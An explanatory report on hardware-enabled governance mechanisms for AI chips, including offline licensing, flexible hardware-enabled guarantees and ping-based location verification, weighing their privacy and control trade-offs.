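# Hardware-enabled governance mechanisms for AI chips, and the privacy arguments for and against them

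## Licences built into chips: RAND's 2024 proposal

Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are features of a computer chip, or of its low-level software, that report on the chip's use or enforce a rule about it. Advocates want HEMs in the chips that train large artificial intelligence (AI) systems, to enforce export controls now and perhaps safety rules or international agreements later. They argue that a good design can do this while disclosing very little about the owner's work. Critics call these features backdoors, meaning ways into a machine that its owner does not know about or cannot control, and warn that they give whoever holds the keys power over everyone else's computers. Much of the disagreement is about what a given design reveals, to whom, and who can stop the chip.

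In January 2024, two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, each published a detailed proposal. Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues wrote RAND's working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Its central idea was a chip that works only while it holds a valid licence.

### Why chips, and why officials lose track of them

Training a large AI model mostly involves multiplying and adding big grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at a time, while an AI chip (usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU, built for data centres) does thousands in parallel. A single chip is still far too slow to train a leading model, so developers spread the work over many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results over fast links. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues,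 2025) gives the example of a frontier developer using more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

A seller can withhold a chip, which makes chips easier to control than data and algorithms that anyone can copy. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies critical machines. O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

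The US government has used this leverage since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, requires an export licence to ship chips above certain performance levels to China and some other countries. Its control list covers the chips under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under entry 4A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the chip entry in October 2023. According to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*, BIS began in January 2026 to review direct US exports of some less powerful chips to China case by case, but still refuses most other shipments there.

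These controls apply at the point of sale. After that, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), neither exporters nor Commerce officials can reliably tell who holds a chip. BIS keeps a blacklist of buyers, but a smuggler can set up a new shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The newer export licences for China require sellers to identify downstream users and prevent unauthorised remote access. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology doubts that anyone can check those conditions once the chips are in China.

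In October 2023, BIS asked for proposals for hardware features that could limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities, and said that chips with such features might be exempted from the controls. RAND's 2024 paper proposed what its subtitle calls "technical solutions to exempt items" that would otherwise fall under 3A090 and 4A090. Under the proposal, manufacturers could sell more chips, but the chips would remain subject to control after sale.

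### Signatures, keys and attestation

HEM proposals build on security features that commercial chips already have, and the basic tool is the digital signature. The holder of a private key, a long secret number, can compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. A chip with "secure boot" checks at start-up that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, and will not start without it. Rollback protection adds a counter that can only go up, so that an owner cannot reinstall an older signed version with a known flaw. The manufacturer can also fuse a secret key into each chip, ideally one that the owner cannot read. In remote attestation, the chip uses this key to sign statements about its identity or state, such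 as which firmware it is running, so that a distant party can check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the RAND paper found keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot and attestation on the H100.

Companies developed such features to protect a chip's user from outsiders. When the features are used for governance, the suspected attacker is the user, who has physical access to the chip and unlimited time to work on it.

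A HEM can report, verify or enforce. Reporting could mean sending a regulator a count of the operations a chip has performed. Verifying means giving an outsider evidence for one claim, such as that a training run stayed under a threshold, without revealing the rest. Enforcing means slowing or stopping the chip when some condition fails. Owners may want to keep secret a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), its training data, the chip's location, or the kind of work the chip is doing. RAND's main proposal comes close to a mechanism that only enforces, which might expose none of this and still leave the owner dependent on someone else's permission.

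### How offline licensing works

The "licence" in offline licensing is a small file that the chip reads, unrelated to the export licence that BIS grants. O'Gara and colleagues break the RAND scheme into a licence that permits a certain amount of work, a meter that counts the work done, and a throttle that limits the chip when the licence runs out. RAND considered many things a meter could count, including running time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. Modern GPUs already track many of these.

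Ansari reports that RAND's version would cut a chip to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. A job that takes a month on a licensed chip would then take more than eight years, and a smuggler with 10,000 expired chips would have the computing power of 100 licensed ones.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, turned the idea into a procedure that existing chips might adopt through a firmware update. It runs as follows:

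1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's device ID and asks for a licence.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a file containing the device ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock).
3. After secure boot, the chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which sits in the firmware. It also checks that the device ID is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
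4. If everything matches, the chip records the licence number in memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally.
5. The meter runs down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and without one it computes nothing at all.

The scheme is called "offline" because the chip doesn't need a constant connection to any outside party. An owner whose machines are on an isolated network could collect the device IDs and apply for licences by email.

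A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would use up a licence for 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 2.6 million seconds, or about 30 days of continuous work. At half load, the same licence would last 60 days. Petrie's own sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last a little under eight days at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second.

The size of a licence also determines how fast a refusal takes effect. If a regulator decides to cut off an owner the day after issuing the 30-day licence, it must wait 29 days for the licence to expire. Shorter licences would reduce this delay, but existing chips may not be able to record enough of them. Petrie proposes recording used licences in one-way memory, whose bits can't be unset, and guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of such bits to spare. If each licence uses one bit and the chip has 50, each licence must last more than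 a month to cover a five-year life. Owners could also hoard unused licences in case the regulator stops issuing them, so Petrie would require attestation that the old licences are spent before the regulator grants new ones.

### What the licensor learns and what it can do

The licensor learns little from this exchange. It sees device IDs, so it knows how many chips an applicant wants to run, and it can estimate from the pace of renewals how much those chips run. No model weights, data or description of the work leave the chip.

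The choice of meter affects how much a licence reveals about a chip's use. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time. A count of running time reveals almost nothing about what the chip was doing. RAND's longer list included measures chosen because they help distinguish workloads. If a licence had separate allowances for arithmetic and for traffic between chips, how fast an owner used up each would hint at whether the owner was training a model across many machines.

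Even if the chips disclose almost nothing, the licence application could reveal much more. Petrie notes that it could ask about the owner, purpose and location. The cryptography does not limit what a regulator may demand in return for its signature.

The licensor can refuse to renew a chip's licence. Petrie first proposes that regulators stop licensing chips that an inspector finds missing. He also suggests that they could delay licences more broadly if a frontier system showed very dangerous capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) builds on that second use and treats offline licensing as a "pause button" with which governments could halt AI development on chips already in use. Both uses rely on the same hardware mechanism, which can disable a law-abiding company's chips as well as a smuggler's.

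A licence scheme disables a chip by withholding permission to run. A stop command would be simpler, but the chip's owner can block it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that no signal reliably reaches a shielded chip in an unknown place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes devices whose rules can change after sale, acknowledges that a licence a device needs for general use is in effect a remote off-switch. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the regulator cited claims that someone could track the chips or disable them remotely.

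Designers can soften this somewhat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions a version of offline licensing that gives the verifier visibility without a veto. Petrie suggests that each licence might need signatures from several regulators, or perhaps from two-thirds of an approved group, mainly so that a thief with one stolen key cannot forge licences. The effect on owners is mixed, because if every regulator must sign, any one of them can shut the chip down by refusing to sign, and under a two-thirds rule any bloc larger than a third can.

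The manufacturer also holds a key, arguably the more important one, which it uses to sign the firmware. The firmware contains the regulator's public key and the metering rules. Petrie considers it an advantage that a later update could introduce finer-grained controls. For the owner, this means that even if the licensor learns little under one version of the firmware, the next version could collect more.

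### The fixed set

RAND's second mechanism limits which chips can work together. The manufacturer groups chips into a pod and authorises them to exchange data at full speed with each other, but communication with anything outside the pod is slow. A foreign buyer could run AI models and train modest ones, but would struggle to join many pods into a cluster big enough to train a frontier model.

In its simplest form, this is the more private and less coercive of the two ideas. The chips need not report anything or ask for renewal, and once they leave the factory, nobody can restrict their use by withholding a licence. But chips in large clusters fail regularly, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, and a pod with fixed membership has no obvious way to accept a replacement. They describe an alternative in which a regulator could raise or lower a cap on the number of connected chips. That would allow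 repairs, but it would again give an outside party control over the chips after they leave the factory.

It is also doubtful that the limit would work. Ansari mentions an idea, stemming from the BIS request, to restrict traffic outside the pod to less than one gigabyte a second, but he found no analysis of which limit would stop frontier training and still permit ordinary scientific computing. Training is also becoming less dependent on fast connections. By Ansari's account, startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. He rates chip-level networking limits as "speculative", the lowest of his four grades of feasibility. O'Gara and colleagues expect the shift to slower connections to weaken licensing less, since a licence applies to each chip wherever it is.

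### Rohlf's objections

The security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) recommended both January papers to his readers but doubted the idea. He thought it looked a lot like digital rights management (DRM), the technology film and software companies use to make a customer's own device enforce the seller's terms.

The description of operating licences as DRM is hard to dispute. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) itself likens them to the product licences that unlock proprietary software. The paper denies that such a lock requires secret monitoring or "back doors", and cites the iPhone, where on-chip mechanisms block unauthorised applications. That is a decent answer to worries about spying, but it does not address the older complaint against DRM, that someone else controls a product you paid for. An operating licence is designed to give someone else that control.

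The commercial precedent for RAND's scheme has also weakened. The proposal compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, under which customers paid to switch on features already in their processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative* reports that Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025, and that server customers had disliked the prospect of paying twice for the same silicon.

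Rohlf's engineering objection is more serious. If every chip contains the same exploitable software flaw, an attacker who finds it once can unlock all of them with little extra effort. The design would have to be "near perfect", in his words, and should at least force an attacker to repeat the work for every chip. Petrie notes that Kulp and colleagues had already made low-effort, repeatable attacks their main concern, and he adopts the same priority. One protection he takes from them is running several meters and comparing the readings to detect tampering with any one of them.

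One of CNAS's two further replies is compulsory patching, in which a security module on each chip would stop the chip from operating until the owner installed the latest firmware. This works if defenders find the flaw first, but it does much less if attackers do, because a chip whose licence check is already broken may no longer need anything from the licensor. Compulsory patching also gives the manufacturer more power over the owner, who could not refuse a new reporting function any more than a security fix.

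The other reply is that the required level of security depends on the opponent. CNAS distinguishes attackers who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and do not care about being discovered. Against the more cautious ones, chips that show lasting evidence of tampering may be enough with occasional inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues for modest expectations, saying that firmware features should reduce the number of working smuggled chips and that they supplement export controls rather than replace them.

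That is a reasonable defence of HEMs as an extra hurdle for smugglers, but a poor one of RAND's proposal, which would exempt chips with the mechanism from export controls and rely on it to do the controls' job. O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, concede that governments might need extremely high confidence before rolling back export controls. Rohlf's standard looks too strict for an extra hurdle but about right for a mechanism that replaces the controls.

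Petrie's 2025 design is largely an attempt to meet it. Instead of one licence check in firmware, each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling a piece of essential logic and requiring its own authorisation. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. A flaw common to all the circuits would still undermine the scheme, so Petrie wants several different designs on the same chip. Protecting the licensing keys would also matter more, since the chips would stop working permanently if someone destroyed every copy. The scheme would help only future chips. For those already sold, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

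Finally, Rohlf argued that the mechanism works only if every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because a determined buyer will choose a chip without it. He pointed to China's plans for 18 new semiconductor projects in 2024. CNAS had already argued that a handful of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips and could agree on a common requirement. That argument was good in 2024 but weakens with time, because every unmodified chip sold adds to the stock outside the scheme. CSIS also warns that visible enforcement features in American chips could push buyers towards companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel.

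### What remains open

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version could reach chips within a year, while CNAS estimated that properly hardened hardware would take 18 months to four years. In April 2026 Ansari still judged that hardware off-switches needed research and development. By December 2024 CNAS was advising starting with a narrow, available mechanism, such as checking which country a chip is in, and continuing to study mechanisms for higher-stakes uses. It feared that rushed designs would force a trade-off between security and usability.

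O'Gara and colleagues drew up their list of unsolved problems after an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They do not know whether today's secure boot can withstand an owner who wants to break it, or how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips. They also leave open which quantities to meter and how much work one licence should allow. A false-alarm rate that is negligible for one chip, they worry, could repeatedly interrupt a training run on thousands. On privacy, they ask for strict limits on the data that leaves a chip and guarantees about how recipients handle it, and they warn that a regulator with too much information and too much power to restrict use would itself be a danger. They write that who should issue the licences is primarily a policy question, though engineers can make it possible for several parties to share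 the job.

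## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: checking rules without revealing the computation

Unlike offline licences, which limit how long a chip runs, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would check what it computes. A flexHEG is a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip, test the chip's work against updatable rules, and issue signed statements about compliance. Its designers hope rival governments could rely on those statements without reading each other's code.

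The original concept came from David Dalrymple, a researcher also known as "davidad". The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set two conditions. First, nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. Second, rule-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo also made a strong privacy claim, that local compliance checks on each device would remove the need for a central registry of chips, location tracking or human inspections.

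The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned three reports on the idea, dated April 2025 and posted on the preprint site arXiv in June 2025. Part I, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple, is an overview. Part II, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the engineering. Part III, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers agreements between states.

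### The guarantee processor and the secure enclosure

The guarantee processor is a small computer between the AI chip and the outside world. In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions entering the chip must pass through it. The processor might also read the chip's memory, performance counters and power consumption. Data traffic matters most for detecting large training runs, because each chip on its own just seems to be multiplying matrices, and only the flow of data between chips shows that ten thousand of them are working on one model.

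Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to determine from these readings whether a workload is allowed. The simplest is to keep detailed logs for a human auditor, but this exposes what a developer wants to hide. A classifier on the device could instead classify the workload from usage patterns. It will sometimes be wrong, and a developer may then have to reveal the real workload to show that it is allowed. A restricted programming framework that offers only permitted operations would avoid such mistakes, but developers would have to adapt their work to it.

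Petrie and Aarne recommend focusing the most ambitious research on a method in which the developer's machines report each operation as they perform it. The guarantee processor then repeats a random sample and compares the results. Suppose it repeats one operation in 1,000 and a cheat cannot predict which. Someone who falsifies 1,000 operations has about a 37% chance of escaping detection (0.999^1000), which falls below 1% for 5,000 operations. Storing the reports is a bigger problem. At Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 10 kilobytes a second per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte every second. No single device could store that much data for long, so the devices would have to share the analysis or summarise the reports as they arrive.

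The output is a certificate that the work complied with a particular rule, signed with a secret key inside the device. This extends remote attestation from the chip's identity and firmware to the computation. The owner decides whether to share the certificate, although a government may demand it.

A secure enclosure surrounds both the guarantee processor and the AI chip so that the owner cannot falsify the readings or extract the signing key. One design embeds a conductive mesh in the walls and measures its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through. The device then erases its secret data, including the key, so it can no longer sign anything. It could also destroy the AI chip by discharging capacitors into it, altering thousands of one-time switches, or igniting a reactive material called nanothermite. The design in Part I keeps this tamper response separate from the guarantee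 processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

How severe the response to tampering must be depends on what the device is for. If it only produces evidence, visible signs of tampering may again be enough. If it enforces limits on future computation, it must be able to disable the chip, because visible signs of tampering would not deter a state that openly abandons the rules.

Sealed enclosures also hinder ordinary maintenance. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems accounted for 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Cooling is also difficult because an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must leave the enclosure without creating an opening for tampering.

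### A compute cap, worked through

Suppose governments agree that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations. Take a developer with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second. A training run using all of them would reach the cap after 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

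The devices need a total that covers every chip that contributed to the model, and a simple running total would count some work twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, A's total would come to 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each chip:

1. Every chip restarts with empty memory, and its guarantee processor opens a log with its own count at zero.
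2. Whenever a chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches the whole log.
3. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the devices add up the entries.

Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log for this cluster would occupy roughly 0.3 megabytes.

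If the developer stops after 250 days, the log will total about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. The devices can then sign a statement that the model used fewer than 10^26 operations. The verifier has to trust that total, but doesn't need the weights, the training data or the code. It also doesn't learn how far below the cap the run stayed.

A developer could evade the cap by stopping just short of it, saving the partly trained model, and loading it again as if it were new training data. A cluster of 100,000 such chips could reach 10^26 operations in 29 days and, by restarting repeatedly, 10^27 in 289 days. Petrie and Aarne suggest either having an auditor inspect incoming data and vouch for it, or having the device accept only data whose hash (a short digital fingerprint) was recorded months earlier. They calculate that with a three-month wait at each restart, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30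 months. The wait is much better for privacy, because an auditor would have to see at least some of the training data.

Part I describes another gap, in which a developer trains several smaller models separately and combines them as modules of a larger system. One safeguard it suggests is ordinary disclosure to a regulator, with developers reporting basic facts about their training runs and the purpose of each model. Making sure nobody has gamed the total may therefore require developers to reveal more than the total itself, which gives away almost nothing.

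### Testing the privacy argument

Advocates describe flexHEGs as privacy-preserving verification, in which the verifier learns whether someone followed a stated rule and as little else as possible. Their argument has three premises: the guarantee processor can read everything relevant, only the agreed answer leaves the device, and the owner can audit the design.

A processor with an interlock can probably read enough to count operations. A module outside the main data path is less reliable, because an owner might feed it false readings. Neither can determine a user's purpose. Part I gives the example of a search for software vulnerabilities, which looks the same whether the searcher wants to repair or exploit them. Nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for an automatic check either. When the device cannot determine compliance, Part I suggests letting the verifier's representative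 read the detailed records in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember. So the privacy argument is strongest for rules about size and weakest for rules about safety or misuse, which are the ones governments ultimately care about.

How much the verifier learns beyond the agreed answer depends partly on how many questions it may ask. Learning whether a total exceeds one threshold reveals little, but ten yes-or-no answers about well-chosen thresholds could narrow the total to about a thousandth of its original range. Hashes can leak information too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording a data centre's traffic as hashes, warns that a verifier could hash guesses at predictable outputs and look for matches.

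How devices form a cluster also affects what an outside authority learns. In one of Petrie and Aarne's versions, each device requests the authority's permission to exchange data with a list of other devices. In the other, it looks up their public keys in a local table, so the authority doesn't learn the size and layout of the cluster.

Part I no longer supports the memo's promise of a world without registries or inspections. It argues that early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, because nobody could justify complete trust in tamper protection before the technology has been widely used. Even if the devices leaked nothing about the computation, inspectors would have to know who owns them and where they are.

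The premise about auditing is the hardest for an owner to confirm. Experts can search an open-source design for backdoors, but the owner receives a sealed chip that may not match it. Someone would have to pick chips at random, take them apart and compare them with the published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to rely less on the factory. One is to use reprogrammable chips called FPGAs, whose uniform structure might make hidden changes easier to spot. The other is to give each device three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which could run the same instructions, with the majority result used when their outputs differ. However, more suppliers may also mean more opportunities for sabotage.

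A chip that matches its design can still be unsafe if the design contains a deliberate weakness that nobody recognises. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They propose that mistrustful states justify every design choice to each other. This is harder for physical defences than for code, partly because makers of secure enclosures often keep their methods secret. A major state might be able to carry out such an audit, but an ordinary company would have to trust someone else's.

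### Who may change the rules

In *flexHEG*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Dalrymple (known as Davidad) sets a stricter standard than the one the reports adopt. He divides control between the owner and a governing authority. The owner must be able to trust that the device will never help anyone covertly read or alter the owner's data, regardless of later firmware updates. The authority controls which computations the chip will run, but only through disclosed policies, with no "secret lever" for shutting an owner down. He wants the authority to be able to update those policies perhaps every ten minutes, in case of an emergency. He also wants the device to work on a connection that lets data in but not out.

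The condition "regardless of later firmware updates" is hard to meet, because a device that accepts any new rule will accept one that requires the owner to report information. To prevent this, the device would need a permanent bottom layer of firmware that rejects such updates, and engineers would have to define "phoning home" and "backdoor" precisely enough for a program to recognise them. Part I, which Dalrymple co-wrote, describes this as most likely infeasible in early versions. It suggests that the best way to keep the spirit of his idea is a device that only verifies compliance and has no mechanism for forcing updates on its owner.

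If governments do want to force updates, they can make each ruleset expire like an offline licence, perhaps after three months.

This flexibility is both the main attraction of the design and the main worry about it. Nobody knows which rules advanced AI will need in five years, and governments could adjust an updatable device as they learn. But they could also use the update channel that raises a compute cap to slow down the kind of model a rival country prefers, and an owner who audits the current firmware can't know what later updates will change.

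The reports' main safeguard is to require signatures from several parties. Under Part III's basic arrangement, every member of a small group of major states must sign each new ruleset, so no government can impose a rule alone. As with jointly signed licences, though, one state could stop the chips by refusing to sign, because the current rules would expire. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. In a group of three, two states could still withhold the extension and demand concessions from the third.

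If five of seven votes are enough to adopt a new ruleset, a state with one or two votes cannot block one that throttles the chips it relies on.

Some problems remain no matter how many parties must sign. If a few signatures are enough to extend the old rules, a state could publicly agree to stricter ones while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. A state that has found a way around the rules could veto the fix. Companies that own the chips may have no vote, and requiring every government's signature does little to protect them if those governments all want closer surveillance of their own companies.

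Aarne and Petrie propose two further limits on the damage. Where chips need an operating licence, a signature from any one of several states could be enough, so an owner would lose access only if all of them refused. A permanent baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights, could also let small clusters run any computation. But making the baseline irrevocable would also prevent anyone from reliably patching its flaws.

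Part III leans towards verification without enforcement, partly because of a simple model of two rival blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. A bloc that breaks it starts a race, which ends in catastrophe with probability d. If there is no catastrophe, the bloc wins with probability p, and winning is worth W. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating does not pay as long as

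W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, p must stay below about 0.74. Under verification alone, the other bloc can respond as soon as it detects cheating, which keeps p close to one half. Under enforced rules, its own chips would still restrict it while the cheating bloc pulled ahead, so p could be higher. The inputs are guesses, and with W = 2 the limit falls to about 0.56. Still, the argument supports verification alone, which is also better for owners because it gives nobody a new way to stop their chips.

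### How far building has come

Part II compares four ways to build a flexHEG, from software that could run on existing machines to custom silicon.

| Build | How it would work | Time to deployment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Existing security features sign records of what ran | Fastest, for limited uses | Developers can run other software without the checks |
| Firmware | New firmware repurposes processors already in the hardware | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Needs the manufacturer's help and relies on existing physical security |
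| Retrofitted hardware | A new component replaces or joins an existing one | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
| Integrated hardware | Chip designers build it into new products | 3.7–7.9 years | Cannot help with chips already sold |

The longest estimate is one to four years to change the leading chip designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier work. For outside developers, Petrie and Aarne favour modifying the network interface controller, which connects a chip to other servers and already sits on a useful data path. They budget $10 million to $100 million for a major project, and their estimates for its parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years before integration. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, the optimistic end of their range even if work had begun at once.

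The effect on performance is also uncertain. In a rough calculation for one task, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fastest traffic between H100s, at 900 gigabytes a second, would take about 3% of each chip's computing power. Ansari considers it an open engineering question how much performance would be lost overall if all of a chip's traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

The goal in the 2024 memo was to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Philanthropists provided some funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* lists a $233,000 award split between Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The Future of Life Institute joined the same funding round, according to its *2024 Grants*. Part II mentions one existing prototype, which takes high-resolution power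 measurements.

Ansari's April 2026 review gives an outside assessment of 20 governance mechanisms. He rates flexHEG's verifiable claims "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype, and cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties "speculative". These grades rest on published work, so private projects could be further ahead. As far as the public record shows, nobody had built either the private check or the shared control meant to prevent its abuse. Citing CNAS, Ansari estimates that sufficiently wide deployment would take about four years after development, and warns that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then.

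Work on individual components continued through 2026. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that confidential computing, which protects data while a processor works on it, can already support governance of smaller models but not yet of frontier-scale systems. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses the electrical current drawn by an Nvidia H200 to check the workload its operator has declared. The recordings include training hidden inside a workload declared as serving a finished model. Such measurements could be one input to a guarantee processor.

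Other researchers are trying to avoid the need for a trusted processor. The June 2026 proposal *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would use passive splitters to copy the signals in a data centre's optical fibres. Its components are established technology or commercial hardware that engineers could quickly reconfigure, but the complete system is "conceptual for now".

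## Verifying where a chip is: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

A flexHEG would need new hardware, but checking roughly where a chip is requires little more than a chip that can sign a message and a server with an accurate clock. In 2024, CNAS recommended starting with this kind of check. Since May 2025, members of the US Congress have been trying to pass the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of location check a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Nvidia has built monitoring software that can help locate its chips. It first offered the software as an option, then announced that some foreign customers would have to use it.

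The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, published by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, estimates that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5–7 billion, into China in 2024. To show how hard smuggling is to catch, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says in his talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* that Nvidia inspected a data centre in Singapore and found everything in order, but that the building was empty within a couple of weeks.

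### Timing a signed reply

GPS seems the obvious way to locate a chip, but its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Most proposals rely on ping-based location verification instead:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
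2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server notes the arrival time and checks the signature. Because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the signal's speed. The chip cannot be further away than that.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, in which light covers 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives a more realistic limit of 1,000 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A round trip from there would take at least 13 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 20 in fibre, so the chip is not in Hainan, although it could be in Malaysia or on much of Sumatra. The 1,500 km limit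 is safer to enforce, since a smuggler might use a microwave link, which is faster than fibre.

An owner can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A congested network, a roundabout cable route or a deliberate pause all make a chip look further away than it is. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little. If the same server waits 25 milliseconds for a reply, the limit grows to 3,750 km, a range that includes much of China, though the chip could still be close to the server. The time the chip spends computing its signature also increases the limit, unless the verifier can be sure that nobody could compute it faster.

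Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within range of all of them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that delay-based schemes look the most promising. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million.

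Published accuracy figures vary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of about 20 miles at best. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives about 50 miles, and Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, also written in support of the bill, gives a median of about 60. These figures can all be right, since a best case should beat a median. A signal in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back, and 0.8 milliseconds to travel 50 miles and back, so the best results need a nearby server and very little unexplained delay. Any of the three figures is accurate enough to tell Singapore from China, but not to show which side of the border a data centre is on if it stands a few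 miles from China.

CSET points out that the method also cannot reliably tell nearby data centres apart or show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents time on a chip in Malaysia, the reply time does not change, because the chip is still in Malaysia. The Commerce Department's rules on remote access, issued in November 2026, address such rentals separately.

The method also assumes that the key and the chip are in the same place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, then leave a small device holding it in Singapore to answer pings while the chip runs in Shenzhen. They propose recognising each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead, and re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. These results are promising, but they are little evidence of how the technique would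 work across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to defeat it.

### What Congress would accept as a check

Foster's first plan, which he described to Reuters in early May 2025, would have directed regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing those without a proper export licence from starting up. It would have combined a location check with the sort of control that makes offline licensing contentious. His talk also pairs the two steps, first detecting that chips have moved and then disabling them.

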